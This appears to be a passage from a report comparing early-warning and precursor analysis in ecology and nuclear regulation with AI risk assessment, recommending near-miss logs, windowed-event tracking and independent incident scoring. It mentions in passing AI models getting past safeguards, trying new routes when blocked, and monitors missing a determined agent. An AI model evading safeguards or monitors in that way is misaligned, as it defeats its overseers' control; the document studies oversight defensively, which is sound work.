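A system can change suddenly without first losing stability slowly. A large enough shock can push it into another state while it is still recovering quickly from small disturbances. The usual theory also assumes a system that settles into a simple equilibrium, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a smooth bowl. *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) showed that ecological models with more complicated dynamics, including chaotic ones, can shift abruptly without the expected rise in variance or other usual signals, so steady fluctuations don't prove that a system is safe.

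Boettiger and Hastings (2012) identified an error in how researchers test early warning signals, which is to collect historical records only of systems that collapsed and check whether variance or autocorrelation rose beforehand. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, they simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point, some of which collapsed by chance after an unlucky run of disturbances. Among these, the standard statistics gave false warnings of an approaching tipping point unusually often, because the run of disturbances that caused a collapse also looked like a loss of stability.

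The bias comes from choosing cases by their outcome. A longer list of collapses would not remove it, because every new case would be chosen the same way. Replicated experiments avoid the bias if researchers count every replicate, including those that do not collapse.

A similar bias could affect AI research. If researchers pick abilities that appeared suddenly and search the earlier scores for a warning sign, they will probably find one, since most scores rise over time. They also need to look for the same sign in models that never acquired the ability, as Howe did.

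### How AI testing differs

| | Reactors | Ecosystems | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | A real fault or disturbance | A change in fluctuations | Success on an easier task |
| Model of the danger | Detailed but incomplete event trees | General theory of stability | A list of steps, often disputed |
| Comparable cases | Dozens of plants over decades | Replicates in the laboratory, few outside it | A few dozen models, many closely related |
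| Pace of change | Mostly slow | Slow in the cases the theory covers | New methods within months |
| Definition of the bad outcome | Core damage | A new stable state | Capability thresholds that developers can redefine |

The nuclear approach is the closer match, because a long network attack resembles an accident sequence. But unlike a reactor component, a model that is blocked on one route may try another. If a quarter of reactor precursors fell outside the plants' risk assessments, event trees for AI will probably miss a larger share.

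Developers also lack the failure rates needed to calculate scores like the nuclear ones. The NRC can estimate from operating experience how often an emergency generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable records of how often an AI monitor misses a determined agent, and the rate may change with the next model. A score of 0.006 for an AI incident would therefore be mostly a guess. Rough classes a factor of ten apart, like those the NRC uses for inspection findings, would better reflect this uncertainty and could still help staff decide which incidents to investigate first.

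Critical slowing down fits AI development less well. The theory describes a single system that keeps returning to the same state and is measured many times. Successive models are different systems, and their scores are supposed to keep rising. A single training run does provide many measurements, but the model changes throughout, and developers alter settings that affect the size of the fluctuations, so variance could rise for either reason. The theory may help with small models under controlled conditions, but there is little reason to expect it to provide a general warning.

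AI researchers have already borrowed parts of the nuclear approach. Pistillo and Stix used the idea of event trees for their zones of precursor capabilities, but did not attach probabilities to the branches. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a framework in which assessors trace paths from a system's features to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. These estimates are numerical, but they come mainly from the assessors' judgement. AI most lacks an equivalent of the part of the NRC's programme that compares such estimates with a long record of real events.

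### Practices worth copying

The easiest practice to adopt is keeping a log of near misses. Reactor operators have to report certain failures even if nobody was harmed. An AI developer could record every case in which a model got past one safeguard but another stopped it, and note which safeguards held. After the Davis-Besse event, the NRC recorded that one of the three barriers against a release of radioactive material was damaged and the other two were unaffected.

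The log should also show which safeguards were out of service at the same time. NRC analysts call such overlaps "windowed events" and search up to a year of a plant's earlier reports for them. On the platforms for Anthropic's contractors, the biology filters and the logging were off at the same time. Each lapse might have looked minor in a separate entry, but together they meant that contractors could ask dangerous questions and leave less evidence.

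Publishing the thresholds is useful only if outsiders can also see the cases that fell below them. The NRC's annual report gives a reason for each event its analysts examined and rejected. A developer could do the same for every alert it judged a false alarm. If the developer later raised a threshold, readers could check whether the earlier cases supported the change.

The NRC also adjusts its counts when its rules change. After it widened its screening around 2000, it found 23 precursors that the earlier rules would have excluded, and it removed them before comparing the two periods. AI developers change their tests much more often, so they have even more need to make such adjustments. Otherwise, a rise in alerts may only reflect more thorough testing.

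Independence is harder to arrange. When the NRC moved the programme to its research office, the commissioners required it to stay separate from licensing, so that the people who approve plants would not also judge the near misses. Still, in 2005 the agency's lawyers raised concerns about conflicts of interest at the laboratory that built many of the risk models. At an AI company, the team that scores an incident should at least not report to the people who want to release the model.

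The pace of nuclear precursor analysis would be too slow for AI. The final score for Davis-Besse came almost three years after the discovery. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow about 500-fold in three years. The NRC has a separate procedure for urgent cases, which produces a first risk estimate within several days and helps decide how closely to inspect the plant. An AI developer needs a similarly quick estimate while the model is still in use, and can do the careful analysis later.
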